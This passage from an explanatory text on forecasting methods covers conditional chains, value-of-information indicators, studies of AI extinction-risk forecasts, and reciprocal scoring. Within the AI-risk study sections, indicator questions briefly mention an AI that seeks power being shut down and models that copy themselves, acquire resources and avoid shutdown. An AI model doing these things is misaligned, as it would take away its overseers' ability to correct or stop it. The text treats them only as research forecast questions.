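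Some researchers argue that comparing a model with one that ignores past violence is misleading, because no forecaster would ignore what is by far the best predictor. The effects of drought or bad government already show up in the record of past violence, so data on these causes add little. The same objection applies whenever a theory beats a deliberately weakened rival. However, past violence doesn't help predict the first outbreak in a peaceful area, where data on causes might still provide a warning. A comparison that averages over all areas is a poor test of how well a model predicts these first outbreaks, because most violence happens where there has been violence before.

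Mittermaier and Gottwick prefer to keep all the data in one model and calculate how much each group of data contributes to its predictions. By this measure the governance data mattered more than the environmental data, at least over the short term, the reverse of the ranking from the models without conflict history. They caution that such results describe how the model works and may not describe the real causes of violence. The contributions also measure how much the data change the model's predictions, not whether those changes make the predictions more accurate.

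## Splitting one distant event into questions that resolve sooner

Eleven civil war onsets were too few to rank five models, and some events have never happened. Forecasters can still split such an event into smaller ones that happen more often or sooner, using chains or indicators. In a chain, the event happens only if each of several steps happens, and the forecaster multiplies the probabilities of the steps to estimate the probability of the event. An indicator is an earlier event whose outcome should raise or lower that estimate, whether or not it is a step toward the main event. For example, a breakdown in arms control talks might raise someone's estimate of the chance of nuclear war, although a war could start without one.

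### Chains of conditional steps

Suppose a reactor melts down only if the outside power fails, the backup generators then fail too, and the operators then fail to restore cooling in time. If each step has a 10 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of a meltdown is

P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B) = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 percent.

An event with a 0.1 percent chance might be split into three steps, each with a 10 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened. The steps are easier to test, because telling a correct forecast from one twice as high takes about 220 cases at 10 percent and about 25,000 at 0.1 percent. But nobody can observe the second step until the first has happened, or the third until the first two have.

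| Step | Cases in which it can be observed | Cases needed for 220 observations |
|---|---|---|
| Power fails | all | 220 |
| Generators fail | 1 in 10 | 2,200 |
| Operators fail | 1 in 100 | 22,000 |

Comparing methods on the last step takes almost as many cases as comparing them on the whole event. In those 22,000 cases the third step would happen about 22 times, and each time would be a meltdown. The rule of 25 occurrences therefore applies to the last step of a chain much as it does to the event itself.

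Splitting the event does save time if someone can observe the later steps without waiting for the earlier ones. Engineers can start a backup generator every month, whether or not the power has failed, and collect 220 observations fairly quickly. Near misses can also help, since international crises that stopped short of war are evidence about how often crises escalate. But few crises have come close to the use of nuclear weapons, so we have the least data on the most important step.

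Tests and near misses are useful only if they resemble the event being forecast. In 2011, an earthquake cut outside power to the Fukushima nuclear plant, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the backup generators. Monthly tests in dry weather could not have shown how often the generators would fail in a flood.

### Dependent steps and compounding errors

The formula for a chain allows for this dependence, because each probability is conditional on the steps before it. Forecasters go wrong when they use the general rate instead. Generators might fail in 10 percent of tests but in 50 percent of the disasters that cut the power, and operators might also fail in half of those disasters. If the chance of such a disaster is 10 percent, the chance of a meltdown is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5 percent, which is 25 times the original estimate.

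Uncertainty shared by all the steps has a similar effect. Suppose a forecaster thinks a plant is equally likely to be well run, with a 2 percent chance of each step, or badly run, with an 18 percent chance of each step. The average chance of each step is 10 percent, and multiplying the averages for the three steps gives a 0.1 percent chance of a meltdown. But the actual chance is the average of 0.02³ and 0.18³, which is about 0.29 percent, almost three times as high.

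Errors in the steps also multiply. A forecaster who says 20 percent instead of 10 on each of three steps gets 0.8 percent instead of 0.1, which is eight times too high. If the errors are independent and each is typically a factor of two in either direction, they partly cancel, and the product is typically off by a factor of about 3.3. The chain then helps only if the forecaster's direct guess would have been further off than that. If all the errors run the same way, each step has to be right to within about 26 percent to keep the product within a factor of two. Telling 10 percent from 12.6 percent takes about 3,300 observations of each step, fifteen times as many as telling 10 from 20.

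The forecaster also chooses how many steps to list, and listing enough of them can make almost anything look unlikely. Ten steps at 80 percent each multiply to 11 percent, and twenty steps at 90 percent each multiply to 12 percent. Skeptics of AI risk have argued that human extinction would need many separate things to go wrong, and people who worry about AI risk have answered that survival needs many separate things to go right. Multiplying the probabilities doesn't settle which list of steps is the better description.

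### Missing paths

A chain gives the probability of one path to an event. The event's total probability includes every path, so a forecaster who has thought of only one path in ten may capture only a tenth of the risk, however careful the estimate. This is seldom a serious problem in medicine. Doctors know what liver damage looks like, so they mainly need to find out how often a new drug causes it. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that advanced AI is different because nobody can list the relevant events. It divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. A forecaster who relies on past disasters covers only the first group.

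They propose having one team write detailed disaster scenarios while insurance underwriters independently estimate the probability and cost of each. The process is then repeated, and each round moves some events from the unimagined group to the imagined one. The American government already does something like the underwriting step for terrorism. It has asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive cesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, with the wind speed and direction specified.

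Carpenter and colleagues show in a mathematical model that, under certain assumptions, this gives more complete and better calibrated estimates than relying on past events alone. They have not tested it against real catastrophes, and nobody could for the rarest ones. The method can also overestimate risk, because every new scenario adds to the total. If the underwriters set each scenario's probability even slightly too high, a team that writes enough scenarios can make almost any disaster look likely. Carpenter and colleagues expect the detail to help, because a detailed story is easier to recognize as implausible.

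### Conditional questions that are never scored

A forecaster can publish the steps of a chain as conditional questions, such as the chance of a war if the talks break down. Metaculus has offered these since 2023. Its announcement, *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023), describes how users link a "parent" question to a "child". Forecasters then give two probabilities for the child, one if the parent event happens and one if it doesn't. Once the parent resolves, only the forecast for the case that occurred counts.

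With voiding, an honest answer still has the best expected score, but most answers about unlikely conditions are wasted. If a condition has a 6 percent chance, an organizer has to pose about 3,700 such questions to collect 220 scored answers. A forecaster who expects an answer to be void also has little reason to work hard on it. And because only one half of each pair is ever scored, a single pair can't show whether the condition made any difference.

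### Tests of accuracy

The evidence that splitting questions improves forecasts is thin, and the recent evidence comes from language models. Bosse and colleagues tested breaking their machine-written questions into smaller ones. This improved the average Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132, a statistically significant gain and somewhat larger than the gap they found between GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 Mini. But a better score on questions about current affairs doesn't show that multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives a better estimate of an event with a 0.1 percent chance. The smaller questions may also have helped by prompting more research.

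Most of the evidence on people concerns how hard they find the task. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked expert forecasters about the risk of human extinction from AI and about events that might precede it. A forecaster's first answers often contradicted each other. For example, someone might put extinction at 0.1 percent, a warning event at 10 percent, and extinction after that event at 5 percent, but the last two numbers imply at least a 0.5 percent chance of extinction. The survey software flagged such answers and asked for revisions. The researchers say that nobody knows whether people's conditional forecasts are accurate, and that there is little experimental evidence on how best to ask for them.

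Splitting a question can also change the answer. In July 2023, eight forecasters in the same study put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.25 percent on average. In early 2024, seven of them considered four possible warning events and estimated the probability of each of the 16 combinations of outcomes, and of extinction given each one. Their answers implied an average of 0.94 percent. Five of the seven had not changed their overall estimate, but the other two had gone from 0.1 to 0.4 percent and from 1 to 4.2 percent. The exercise may have helped those two notice something they had missed, or they may have reacted to the news of the previous months. Either way, we can't tell whether the higher average is closer to the truth.

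### The value of information

An indicator is useful if its outcome would change the estimate, even if it isn't a step in the chain leading to the event. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition*, Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed in *Foreign Affairs* using clusters of indicator questions as early signs of which imagined future is arriving. Indicators can be compared by their value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects to gain from learning the answer.

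Suppose a forecaster puts a risk at 10 percent. An indicator has a 20 percent chance of happening, and the forecaster would raise the estimate to 30 percent if it happens and lower it to 5 percent if it doesn't. These numbers are consistent, because 0.2 × 30 percent plus 0.8 × 5 percent is 10 percent. Without the indicator, the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. With it, the expected score is

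0.2 × (0.3 × 0.7) + 0.8 × (0.05 × 0.95) = 0.042 + 0.038 = 0.08.

The value of information is the difference, 0.01, or 11 percent of the 0.09 that the forecaster would gain by knowing the final outcome. It also equals the average squared change in the estimate, so an indicator can be valuable because it could change the estimate a lot or because it is likely to change it. If the forecaster's estimate would stay the same whatever happened, the value is zero. For example, one participant in a study of AI risk put the risk at 3 percent, and also at 3 percent if AI played a part in very destructive cyberattacks. The Forecasting Research Institute uses this example to explain the measure in *adversarial-collab*, the published data from that study.

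McCaslin and colleagues use a version based on the log score and divide it by the largest possible value. In the example above, this gives 14 percent of the maximum instead of 11 percent. The division matters because someone with a low estimate can't expect to learn much in absolute terms. A forecaster at 0.1 percent can't coherently assign more than a 10 percent chance to ever moving to 1 percent or higher, because a 10 percent chance of reaching 1 percent already accounts for the whole 0.1 percent.

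The measure depends entirely on the forecaster's own conditional forecasts, so a badly mistaken forecaster can assign a high value to a useless indicator. A change in the estimate also does not mean that the indicator causes the change in risk. For example, someone who thinks strict AI regulation makes the world safer might still raise their estimate of the risk on hearing that it has passed, because governments would probably act only after something alarming had happened.

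### The conditional trees study

McCaslin and colleagues looked for the most valuable indicators for one question, whether AI will reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100. Between May 2022 and October 2023 they interviewed 21 experts, most of them concerned about AI risk, and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person gave a probability of extinction and then named events, usually for about 2030, 2050 and 2070, that had at least a 10 percent chance of happening and would change that probability a great deal. The researchers offered 1,000 dollars to anyone whose idea became one of the most valuable questions.

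The team turned these ideas into 75 questions with precise rules for deciding the answers. To save time, eight superforecasters first spent about a minute on each question. The team then picked 13 for closer study, including two popular questions from Metaculus and two chosen at random from the lowest rated. The superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each of these, and each of 11 experts answered three or six of them. On average, the superforecasters put the chance of extinction at 0.25 percent and the experts put it at 16.8 percent. The figures below are average values of information, as a percentage of the maximum.

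| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030, AI systems keep many people from voting, traveling or using their money | 3.55 | 1.26 |
| By 2030, revenue from deep learning has doubled every two years | 1.68 | 0.64 |
| By 2050, developers shut down a costly AI that has sought power | 1.59 | 3.00 |
| By 2070, no highly capable AI is also reliably aligned with human aims | 0.37 | 14.71 |
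| By 2040, AI matches human intelligence (a popular Metaculus question) | 0.14 | 4.19 |

Superforecasters rated the questions from the interviews as much more informative than popular AI questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were rated nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). For later questions the factor was eleven, but it was not statistically significant. Unsurprisingly, a deliberate search for informative questions did better than a list of popular ones. The comparison also rests on superforecasters who thought the risk was small. The experts rated the Metaculus question about human intelligence as more informative than most of the questions from the interviews.

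The averages are also sensitive to single answers. One superforecaster supplied most of the value of the question about voting, travel and money. This forecaster gave the event a 0.5 percent chance but would have raised their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1 to 10 percent if it happened, which put the question's value at 25 percent of the maximum. We calculate that the average falls from 3.55 percent to about 0.5 percent when only the other seven are counted. None of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant. The quick first round also poorly predicted which questions the experts would value. Colleagues standing in for the experts had ranked one question in the bottom half, but the experts gave it the second-highest value of those resolving by 2030.

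The experts found the later questions much more informative. These averaged 5.9 percent of the maximum, against 0.63 percent for questions resolving by 2030. This is a problem for the whole approach, because indicators are meant to provide information soon. An event in 2070 is more informative about 2100 than one in 2030, but few people in today's debate will be alive to use that information.

In August 2024, McCaslin and colleagues posted the extinction question, four of the best indicators and the matching conditional pairs on Metaculus, where anyone can answer them. The series, *Conditional Trees* (2024), closes in July 2100. The researchers also suggest asking their participants again as the 2030 questions resolve, to see whether the participants change their estimates as they said they would.

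### Indicators that separate forecasters

An indicator with a high value of information would change a forecaster's mind, but it wouldn't necessarily show whether the forecaster was right. Suppose one person puts a risk at 20 percent and another at 0.1 percent, and both give an indicator a 20 percent chance. If it happens, the first might go to 40 percent and the second to 0.4. Both have revised their estimates a lot, but the likelihood ratio between them is 1, so an onlooker has no more reason to trust one over the other than before. If the first had given the indicator a 40 percent chance and the second 5 percent, the evidence would favor the first by 8 to 1 if it happened and the second by about 1.6 to 1 if it didn't.

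For the same reason, an indicator that both people consider equally likely can't be expected to bring them together. Let c be the probability they both give it. Each person's present estimate is the average of the two estimates they would hold afterward, weighted by c and 1 − c. Subtracting one person's estimate from the other's gives

gap now = c × (gap if it happens) + (1 − c) × (gap if it doesn't).

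Suppose two people disagree about the distant event but give the same probability to a question that resolves sooner. If one answer to that question would narrow the gap between their forecasts, the other answer must widen it, and on average the gap stays the same. The earlier question can be expected to narrow their disagreement only if they also disagree about that question.

The Forecasting Research Institute measures how much two people expect the answer to a question to reduce their disagreement, and calls this the value of discrimination. In one of the institute's examples, Alice puts the risk at 1 percent and Bob puts it at 40. They agree that it would be 90 percent if AI transformed the economy by 2030 and below 1 percent otherwise. Learning whether it did would end almost all of their disagreement, which comes from Alice giving the transformation a 1 percent chance and Bob giving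 it 44.

*Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* describes another use for conditional questions, in which one person adopts the structure of another's reasoning but puts in their own probabilities. Two people who do this with the same chain of reasoning can see which step they disagree about. They may also find that they don't think in the same steps at all, which a list of questions about a single outcome can hide.

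### The adversarial collaboration on AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute looked for questions like Alice and Bob's in a real dispute. It ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find evidence that would settle the matter. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, it brought together 22 people with very different estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse that lasts at least a million years. The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 concerned participants were experts, many of them recommended by the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, which also makes grants for work on AI risk.

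The participants debated on a private website and in one-to-one video calls, where each had to summarize the other's view. The typical skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31. The median skeptic moved from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the median concerned participant from 25 to 20 percent. Little of the concerned group's change came from the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited new government and public attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Both groups could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the remaining gap well.

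Such stubbornness is common. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34 percent reported a change of belief, 24 percent reported none, and for the other 41 percent the answer was complicated.

The participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for questions that would resolve by 2030. The staff turned the most promising into 33 questions, on which participants spent about ten minutes each, and chose a few for an hour's work. The best question for closing the gap was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. METR tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The institute paired each skeptic with each concerned participant, and this question was the best one for 49 of the 121 pairs.

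The institute expects that learning whether METR finds the abilities will narrow the median pair's gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, closing about 5 percent of the disagreement. The skeptic in this pair began at 0.2 percent and the concerned participant at 22.9. If METR finds the abilities, the skeptic would move to 0.22 percent and the concerned participant to 30.5, widening the gap to about 30 points. If it doesn't, the concerned participant would fall to 19.4 percent, narrowing the gap to about 19 points. The expected narrowing therefore comes from the years passing without METR finding the abilities. The skeptic gave this finding a 15 percent chance and the concerned participant 31.5 percent, so a finding would favor the concerned participant by only about 2 to 1, and no finding would favor the skeptic by about 1.2 to 1.

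The group medians show how much an indicator's effect on the estimates can differ from its power to separate the forecasters. The ratio in the table shows which group the answer would favor and by how much. The ratios are only illustrations, because the medians in a row can come from different people.

| By 2030 | Chance given by concerned / skeptics | Concerned group's risk if yes / if no | Skeptics' risk if yes / if no | Ratio if yes | Ratio if no |
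|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US requires testing of AI before release | 80% / 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 8 to 1, concerned | 4.5 to 1, skeptics |
| METR finds the dangerous abilities | 25% / 1% | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.1% | 25 to 1, concerned | 1.3 to 1, skeptics |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% / 5% | 2% / 24% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 6.7 to 1, concerned | 1.2 to 1, skeptics |
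| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 24% | 0.12% / 0.1% | 2 to 1, skeptics | 1.1 to 1, concerned |

An agreed solution to alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, would cut the concerned group's estimate from about 24 percent to 2. But both groups thought it equally likely, so it would not show that either had forecast better. A testing law had no value of information for the median member of either group, so anyone looking for questions that would change minds would reject it. Yet it separates the groups better than almost any other question on the list, because one group expected the law and the other didn't.

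The question of whether alignment researchers will halve their estimates had the worst value of discrimination of all, because the institute expects the answer to widen the typical pair's disagreement by about 10 percent. If the researchers do halve their estimates, the concerned group will have forecast that event better than the skeptics did, but will also have moved most of the way toward the skeptics on the risk itself. It is more likely that they won't, and the concerned group's estimate of the risk would then rise to 32 percent.

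AI has since solved novel mathematical problems. If that meets the exact wording of the institute's question, the answer favors the skeptics by 2 to 1, but by the participants' own account it should hardly change anyone's estimate of the risk.

An organizer who wants to compare the groups could add up many such ratios, but the ratios aren't independent. Faster progress in AI would make several yes answers more likely at once, so the effective number of questions is smaller than 33. The Forecasting Research Institute didn't ask how the events were related, so it doesn't know how participants would react to several of them together.

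Apart from the METR question, the two groups mostly valued different questions. The concerned group's best questions were about alignment research, and the skeptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power. Each group's most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the skeptics, it was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction at 5 percent or more. The institute thinks the most likely reason is that such a change would mean those people had learned something surprising. Such a question leaves the problem unsolved, because those people would still need evidence to change their minds.

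Much of the disagreement is about what happens after 2030, which questions resolving by then can't cover. When the institute asked about a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the median estimates were 40 percent for the concerned group and 30 percent for the skeptics. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the skeptics expected this by 2450. The peer-reviewed version of the study is Rosenberg's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), published in *Risk Analysis*.

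## Scoring forecasters against one another before the answer is known

The people who debated AI risk for the Forecasting Research Institute have to wait until 2030 for answers to the questions they found most useful. An evaluator can make a first assessment much sooner by comparing forecasters with one another. The simplest way is to average everyone's forecasts today and measure how far each person's forecast is from the average. This score is intersubjective, because it depends on what other forecasters think and not on what happens. It relies on an old finding that a crowd's combined estimate is usually more accurate than most of its members' estimates. If that holds for the question being forecast, people close to the crowd are probably close to the truth.

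### Less noise, but a risk of bias

Suppose an event has a true probability of 30 percent, and one forecaster says 30 percent while another says 40. Under the Brier score, the first forecaster loses by 0.13 if the event happens and wins by 0.07 if it doesn't. Their average advantage is 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.092.

Now put the crowd's estimate, c, in place of the outcome. The gain of the forecaster at 30 becomes

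(0.4 − c)² − (0.3 − c)² = 0.07 − 0.2c.

If the crowd says exactly 30 percent, the gain is 0.01 on every question. If the crowd is right on average but typically misses by 5 points, the gain still averages 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.01. That is about a ninth of the standard deviation from scoring against outcomes, so telling the two forecasters apart takes about 6 questions instead of about 520. If the crowd typically misses by 10 points, it still takes only about 25.

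Scoring against the crowd can favor the worse forecaster when the crowd's errors run in the same direction. If the crowd's estimate is 6 points too high on average, it averages 36 percent, which is closer to 40 than to 30, so the worse forecaster gets the better score on average. The table shows the chance that the forecaster at 30 gets the better score. In both crowd columns, the estimate also varies by about 5 points from question to question.

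| Questions | Scored on outcomes | Scored on a crowd that is right on average | Scored on a crowd that is 6 points too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | over 99% | 26% |
| 100 | about 85% | almost 100% | 2% |
| 500 | 99% | almost 100% | almost 0% |

If the crowd is biased enough to rank two forecasters wrongly, adding questions makes the wrong ranking more certain. The ranking flips once the crowd's average estimate passes the midpoint between the two forecasts, so the closer the forecasts are, the less bias the comparison tolerates. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) proves more generally that scoring by squared distance from the crowd's estimate rewards honest forecasts exactly when that estimate equals the true probability on average, even if it is wrong on individual questions.

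### Partway through a tournament

An organizer choosing an elite team of forecasters would rather not wait a whole season to find the best ones. Atanasov, Karger and Tetlock (2023) address this problem in *Full Accuracy Scoring Accelerates the Discovery of Skilled Forecasters*, whose title states their conclusion. One way to save time is to score forecasts on resolved questions against the outcomes and forecasts on open questions against the crowd's forecast, then add the two scores.

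How well such a mixture works depends on the crowd. Suppose 10 of 100 questions have resolved, and the same two forecasters forecast 30 and 40 percent. The ten outcomes alone favor the better forecaster about 65 percent of the time. Adding the 90 open questions raises this to over 99 percent if the crowd is right on average, but lowers it to about 40 percent if the crowd is 6 percentage points too high.

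Real crowds lie somewhere in between. Witkowski and colleagues tested one using forecasts from the third year of the Good Judgment Project, which 426 people made in the first week of each of 98 questions. Their crowd estimate was the average forecast with its odds squared, which pushes it toward 0 or 1. They took 210 pairs of forecasters who had answered at least 60 of the same questions. For each pair, they drew 30 questions at random and used the outcomes to pick the better forecaster. They then drew up to 30 other questions, picked the better forecaster once by outcomes and once by distance from the crowd estimate, and counted how often each method agreed with the first pick.

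Two verdicts from outcomes, on 30 questions each, agreed 71 percent of the time. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if each is right with probability w,

w² + (1 − w)² = 0.71,

which makes w about 82 percent. By similar reasoning, distance from the crowd on 30 questions named the better forecaster about 73 percent of the time. The crowd had been slightly ahead of outcomes with one to four questions but fell behind from the fifth on. Witkowski and colleagues read the slower improvement as a sign that their crowd estimate was somewhat biased.

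By a rough calculation, scoring forecasters by their distance from the crowd on 30 questions was about as useful as scoring them on ten resolved questions. This is far from the ideal case, in which 6 questions are as useful as 520, but the evaluator has the scores after a week instead of months. Distance from the crowd was more useful for predicting who would do best on the questions still open. It identified the eventual winner on those 30 questions 71 percent of the time, as often as the outcomes of 30 other questions did.

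### Scores that need no outcomes

In the talk *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*, Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho tested two scores that don't use the outcome. The distance score is the squared gap between the forecast and the crowd's estimate. The expected Brier score averages the Brier scores a forecaster would get under each possible outcome, weighted by the crowd's probabilities.

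Their example is a student who gives a 15 percent chance to finishing a dissertation before the end of 2022, while a crowd of experts gives it 25 percent. On the doubled Brier scale, the student would score 1.445 by finishing in time and 0.045 by finishing late, so the expected score is

0.25 × 1.445 + 0.75 × 0.045 = 0.395.

This equals the distance score of 0.02 plus 0.375, by the algebra that justifies the Brier score. The 0.375 depends only on the crowd, so two people who answer the same question at the same time rank in the same order under either score.

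In the experiment, 406 people recruited online made forecasts in up to five rounds, three weeks apart, and 175 of them took part in every round. The questions covered the economy, American politics and COVID-19. Among the 175, the correlation between a person's average expected Brier score and average actual Brier score was 0.66. Himmelstein and colleagues split the 11 questions into groups of five and six in all 462 possible ways. Expected scores on one group of questions predicted accuracy on the other almost as well as actual scores on the first group did. The person with the best expected score was roughly as accurate as the average of a much larger random group.

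The score mainly identifies bad forecasters, whose large errors put them far from the crowd. It separated strong forecasters from one another less clearly. Smaller crowds chosen by expected score were as accurate as large random ones, but not more accurate. This is expected, because the score can't distinguish a forecaster who knows more than the crowd from one who is wrong.

Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, imagine 20 equally skilled forecasters, 19 of whom give the same answer. The twentieth gives a very different one, perhaps because of useful information that nobody else has. Any measure of closeness to the crowd ranks this person last. A contribution score, which measures how much the crowd's accuracy drops when one person's forecasts are left out, could show the twentieth forecaster's value, but only after the outcomes are known. Surrogate scoring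 assumes that the crowd is biased and models that bias, so its results depend on how good the model is.

The correlation of 0.66 is also limited evidence about other questions, because it comes from 11 questions, most of them about November 2020 and several about the same election or the same epidemic. It shows that this crowd was fairly accurate on these questions. If the crowd had been badly wrong about the epidemic, the same method would have given good scores to the people who shared its mistake.

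### Predicting another group's median

Forecasters who know they will be compared with the crowd have a reason to guess what the crowd will say, and some researchers ask them to do exactly that. *The Wisdom of Many in Few* found that evaluating people by asking what they expect others to believe can still reward honesty. In reciprocal scoring, this guess is the whole task. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, divide forecasters with strong records into two separate groups and pay each person according to how close they come to the other group's median forecast, so they can score forecasts on questions that may never resolve.

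The obvious worry is that people could agree on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues illustrate it with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can submit 0 with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling. They win a prize only if all three answers match. The game has three equilibria, meaning situations in which nobody gains by changing only their own answer:

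- All three submit 0.
- All three submit 100 million.
- All three submit 500 million.

The organizer wants the third outcome but can't enforce it, because they don't know the careful answer either. Karger and colleagues rule out the other two by assuming that Anna always does the hard work, and that Bob and Charlie know at least one forecaster does, though they needn't know who. The researchers also assume everyone believes that careful forecasters will reach the same answer. Bob and Charlie can then win only by matching a careful forecaster, so they have to be careful too.

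The second part of the assumption matters most for one-off events. In the Reuters poll, professional economists put the chance of a Greek exit anywhere from 5 to 60 percent, so careful work doesn't always lead to one answer. If Bob thinks a careful forecaster might reach 100 million or 500 million, he has to guess which kind he faces. And 500 million is only the answer that diligent people reach, so it could still be wrong.

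### What a published estimate does to the incentive

Karger and colleagues also give a more formal model. Each forecaster pays for effort and receives a private clue about the true value, which is more precise the more effort he or she makes. The forecaster then loses utility according to

a × (forecast − truth)² + b × (forecast − average of the others)²,

where a is how much the forecaster cares about being right and b is the size of the prize for matching. The best forecast is a weighted average of what the forecaster expects the truth to be and what he or she expects the others to say. Since everyone's clue is unbiased and nobody has any other information, both expectations equal the forecaster's own clue. Reporting it honestly is therefore best, and a bigger prize buys more effort.

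That result changes if everyone has also seen the same published estimate, such as the median of an earlier survey. Suppose the published number and each private clue are equally reliable. An honest forecaster gives each half the weight. A forecaster who wants to match the others knows that they have all seen the published number but not the private clue, so he or she leans toward the published number. The others reason the same way, which pushes everyone further toward it. If r is the share of the reward that comes from matching, b/(a + b), the weight on the private clue settles at

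(1 − r) / (2 − r).

When forecasters care only about being right (r = 0), they give equal weight to their own research and the published median. The weight on their own research falls to a third if matching other forecasters matters as much as being right, and to zero if only matching matters. Suppose a forecaster's own research suggests a risk of 5 percent and the published median is 1 percent. Her honest forecast is 3 percent, but she would report about 2.3 percent if the two motives were equal and 1 percent if she cared only about the prize for matching. If everyone in a second tournament cared only about that prize, its median would repeat the first tournament's, whatever the participants had learned.

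### An experiment with three ways of paying

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers would soon be known. They asked people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including COVID-19 cases in India, the oil price, the temperature in Sydney and the number of earthquakes worldwide. Participants gave five numbers for each quantity, ranging from the 5th to the 95th percentile of their forecast.

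The researchers randomly assigned 1,284 people to three conditions. In the first, the five people with the best Brier scores each won 100 dollars. In the reciprocal condition, the same prizes went to the five whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of 17 superforecasters, who were competing for accuracy prizes. In the control condition, a lottery picked the five winners.

The table shows the median error in each condition, on a scale where the control group's average is zero and its standard deviation is one. Lower values are better.

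| Condition | People | Error of the middle forecast | Error of all five numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal and Brier scoring were indistinguishable on the middle forecast, which the researchers had chosen in advance as their main measure (p = 0.40), and both beat the control condition. Brier scoring was slightly better on all five numbers together (p = 0.03). That may be weak evidence of greater accuracy, because the measure adds up the squared distance of each number from the outcome, which favors narrow ranges. The Brier group's typical range was narrower than the reciprocal group's on eight of the ten questions and about the same on the other two.

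Because assignment was random, the prizes almost certainly caused the improvement over the control group on these ten questions. But ten questions about the same day, five of them about COVID-19, can't show that reciprocal scoring would match Brier scoring on other questions. As with the training courses, having more than a thousand participants doesn't make up for the narrow set of questions.

It is also unclear whether the reciprocal group succeeded by predicting the panel. On seven of the ten questions, the Brier group's median forecast was closer to the superforecasters' median than the reciprocal group's was, although only the reciprocal group was trying to match it. A simpler explanation is that people try harder when they expect someone to check their work. The reciprocal group typically spent 44 minutes on the survey, the Brier group 41, and the control group 37.

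Another important difference between the experiment and the intended use is that the superforecasters whom the reciprocal group tried to match expected to be scored on outcomes. Two groups predicting each other's answers to a question that will never resolve don't have that incentive to be accurate, and the experiment didn't test such a case.

### Thirteen policies against COVID-19

In the second study, Karger and colleagues recruited two teams of about a dozen people with excellent forecasting records in August 2020. The teams estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year, and how many would die under each of 13 policies, two of which were bundles of several measures. The estimated effect of each policy is the difference between the first estimate and the estimate under that policy.

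The questions included an instruction to assume that the policy took effect immediately and everything else stayed the same. Otherwise, as in the earlier example of AI regulation, forecasters' answers would have partly reflected that governments are more likely to require masks when an epidemic is severe.

For the first four days, forecasters worked alone and could not see their team's median. They then had the rest of the two weeks to discuss and revise. The teams never communicated with each other, yet the correlation between their rankings of the policies was 0.83. Both teams expected a bundle of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to reduce deaths the most, with a combined estimate of over 40,000 fewer deaths in 2020.

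Part of this agreement required no knowledge of epidemics, because a ban on gatherings of more than 10 people includes the ban on gatherings of more than 50, and a bundle of measures should normally do at least as much as any one of them. The teams also read the same epidemiological models and news. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* praised the method but noted that forecasters could match the research by finding the best paper and reporting its results.

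Later studies supported some of the ranking. A study of 114 areas in Europe also found that limits on large gatherings did little, and that strict mask rules probably did more than closing schools. The teams rated the stay-at-home order as the most effective single policy, but several studies found only weak evidence for such orders. Karger and colleagues suggest that the order in their question was stricter than most real ones. Astral Codex Ten suggests instead that the researchers measured what such orders add to other restrictions, while the forecasters counted their total effect.

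The forecasts of total deaths could be checked, and they were too low. The forecasters' median for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but the official count was just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. A forecaster who had said 300,000 for 2021 would have been far closer to the truth than the median but would have received a very poor reciprocal score.

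### Rare and one-off events

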